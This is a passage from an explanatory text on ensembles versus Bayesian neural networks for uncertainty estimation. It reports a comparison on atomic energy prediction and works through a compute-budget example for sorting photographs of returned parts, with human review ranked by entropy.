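Farris and colleagues compared a five-member ensemble with two Bayesian networks at predicting atomic energies. On organic molecules, 53% of the quarter of predictions the ensemble was most uncertain about were also in the quarter with the largest errors, against 35% and 33% for the Bayesian networks. On titanium dioxide, the better Bayesian network tied with the ensemble. The ensemble took 1.3 hours to train on the full titanium dioxide data, compared with 1.2 and 0.9 hours for the Bayesian networks, but it processed the test set in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.64 and 0.71 seconds, because each Bayesian prediction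 used 20 draws. The Bayesian networks were better at predicting the forces on atoms when data were scarce. Neither approach is always better, and in the genomics results 100 passes through one network ranked inputs as well as ten separate networks did.

### Choosing on a budget

Suppose a company wants to sort photographs of returned machine parts. It has 50,000 labelled photographs, and training one network takes 300 epochs, or ten hours on its graphics processor. It has 60 hours of processor time to cover both training and a year of predictions. About 20,000 new photographs arrive each day, some showing parts that are not in the training data, and staff can check 1,000 a day by hand.

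If we again count training on an image as three predictions, ten hours is enough for 45 million predictions. A year of photographs is 7.3 million images, so five members make 36.5 million predictions, which takes about eight hours.

| Option | Training | Predictions for a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 10 hours | 1.6 hours | 12 hours |
| Five snapshots from one run | 10 hours | 8 hours | 18 hours |
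| Five separate networks | 50 hours | 8 hours | 58 hours |
| One network with five times the computation | 50 hours | 8 hours | 58 hours |

BatchEnsemble is hard to place in the table. With five members and 50% more epochs, it would take up to 75 hours to train if the network already uses the processor's full capacity, and perhaps under 20 if it doesn't.

Five separate networks are the best choice here. They fit the budget, and snapshots did poorly on photographs of unknown parts in Thuy and Benoit's test. The large network might well match them, but the company would have to find good settings for it, and one failed run would use up most of the budget, whereas four networks would remain if one of the five small runs failed. With only 20 hours, the company should train one network, rank photographs by its entropy, and try snapshots only if it can compare the two methods on held-out images.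 If the sorting had to run on a small device, the company could distil the five networks into one.

The company should rank the photographs by the entropy of the average prediction rather than by disagreement alone, and send the 900 with the highest entropy to staff each day. Staff should use their other 100 daily checks on photographs drawn at random from the rest, because no ranking can reveal an error that all five networks make with confidence. If 2% of the unchecked answers are wrong, the random checks will find about 60 errors a month. Staff can then see which parts the ensemble confuses and add labelled photographs of them to the training data.
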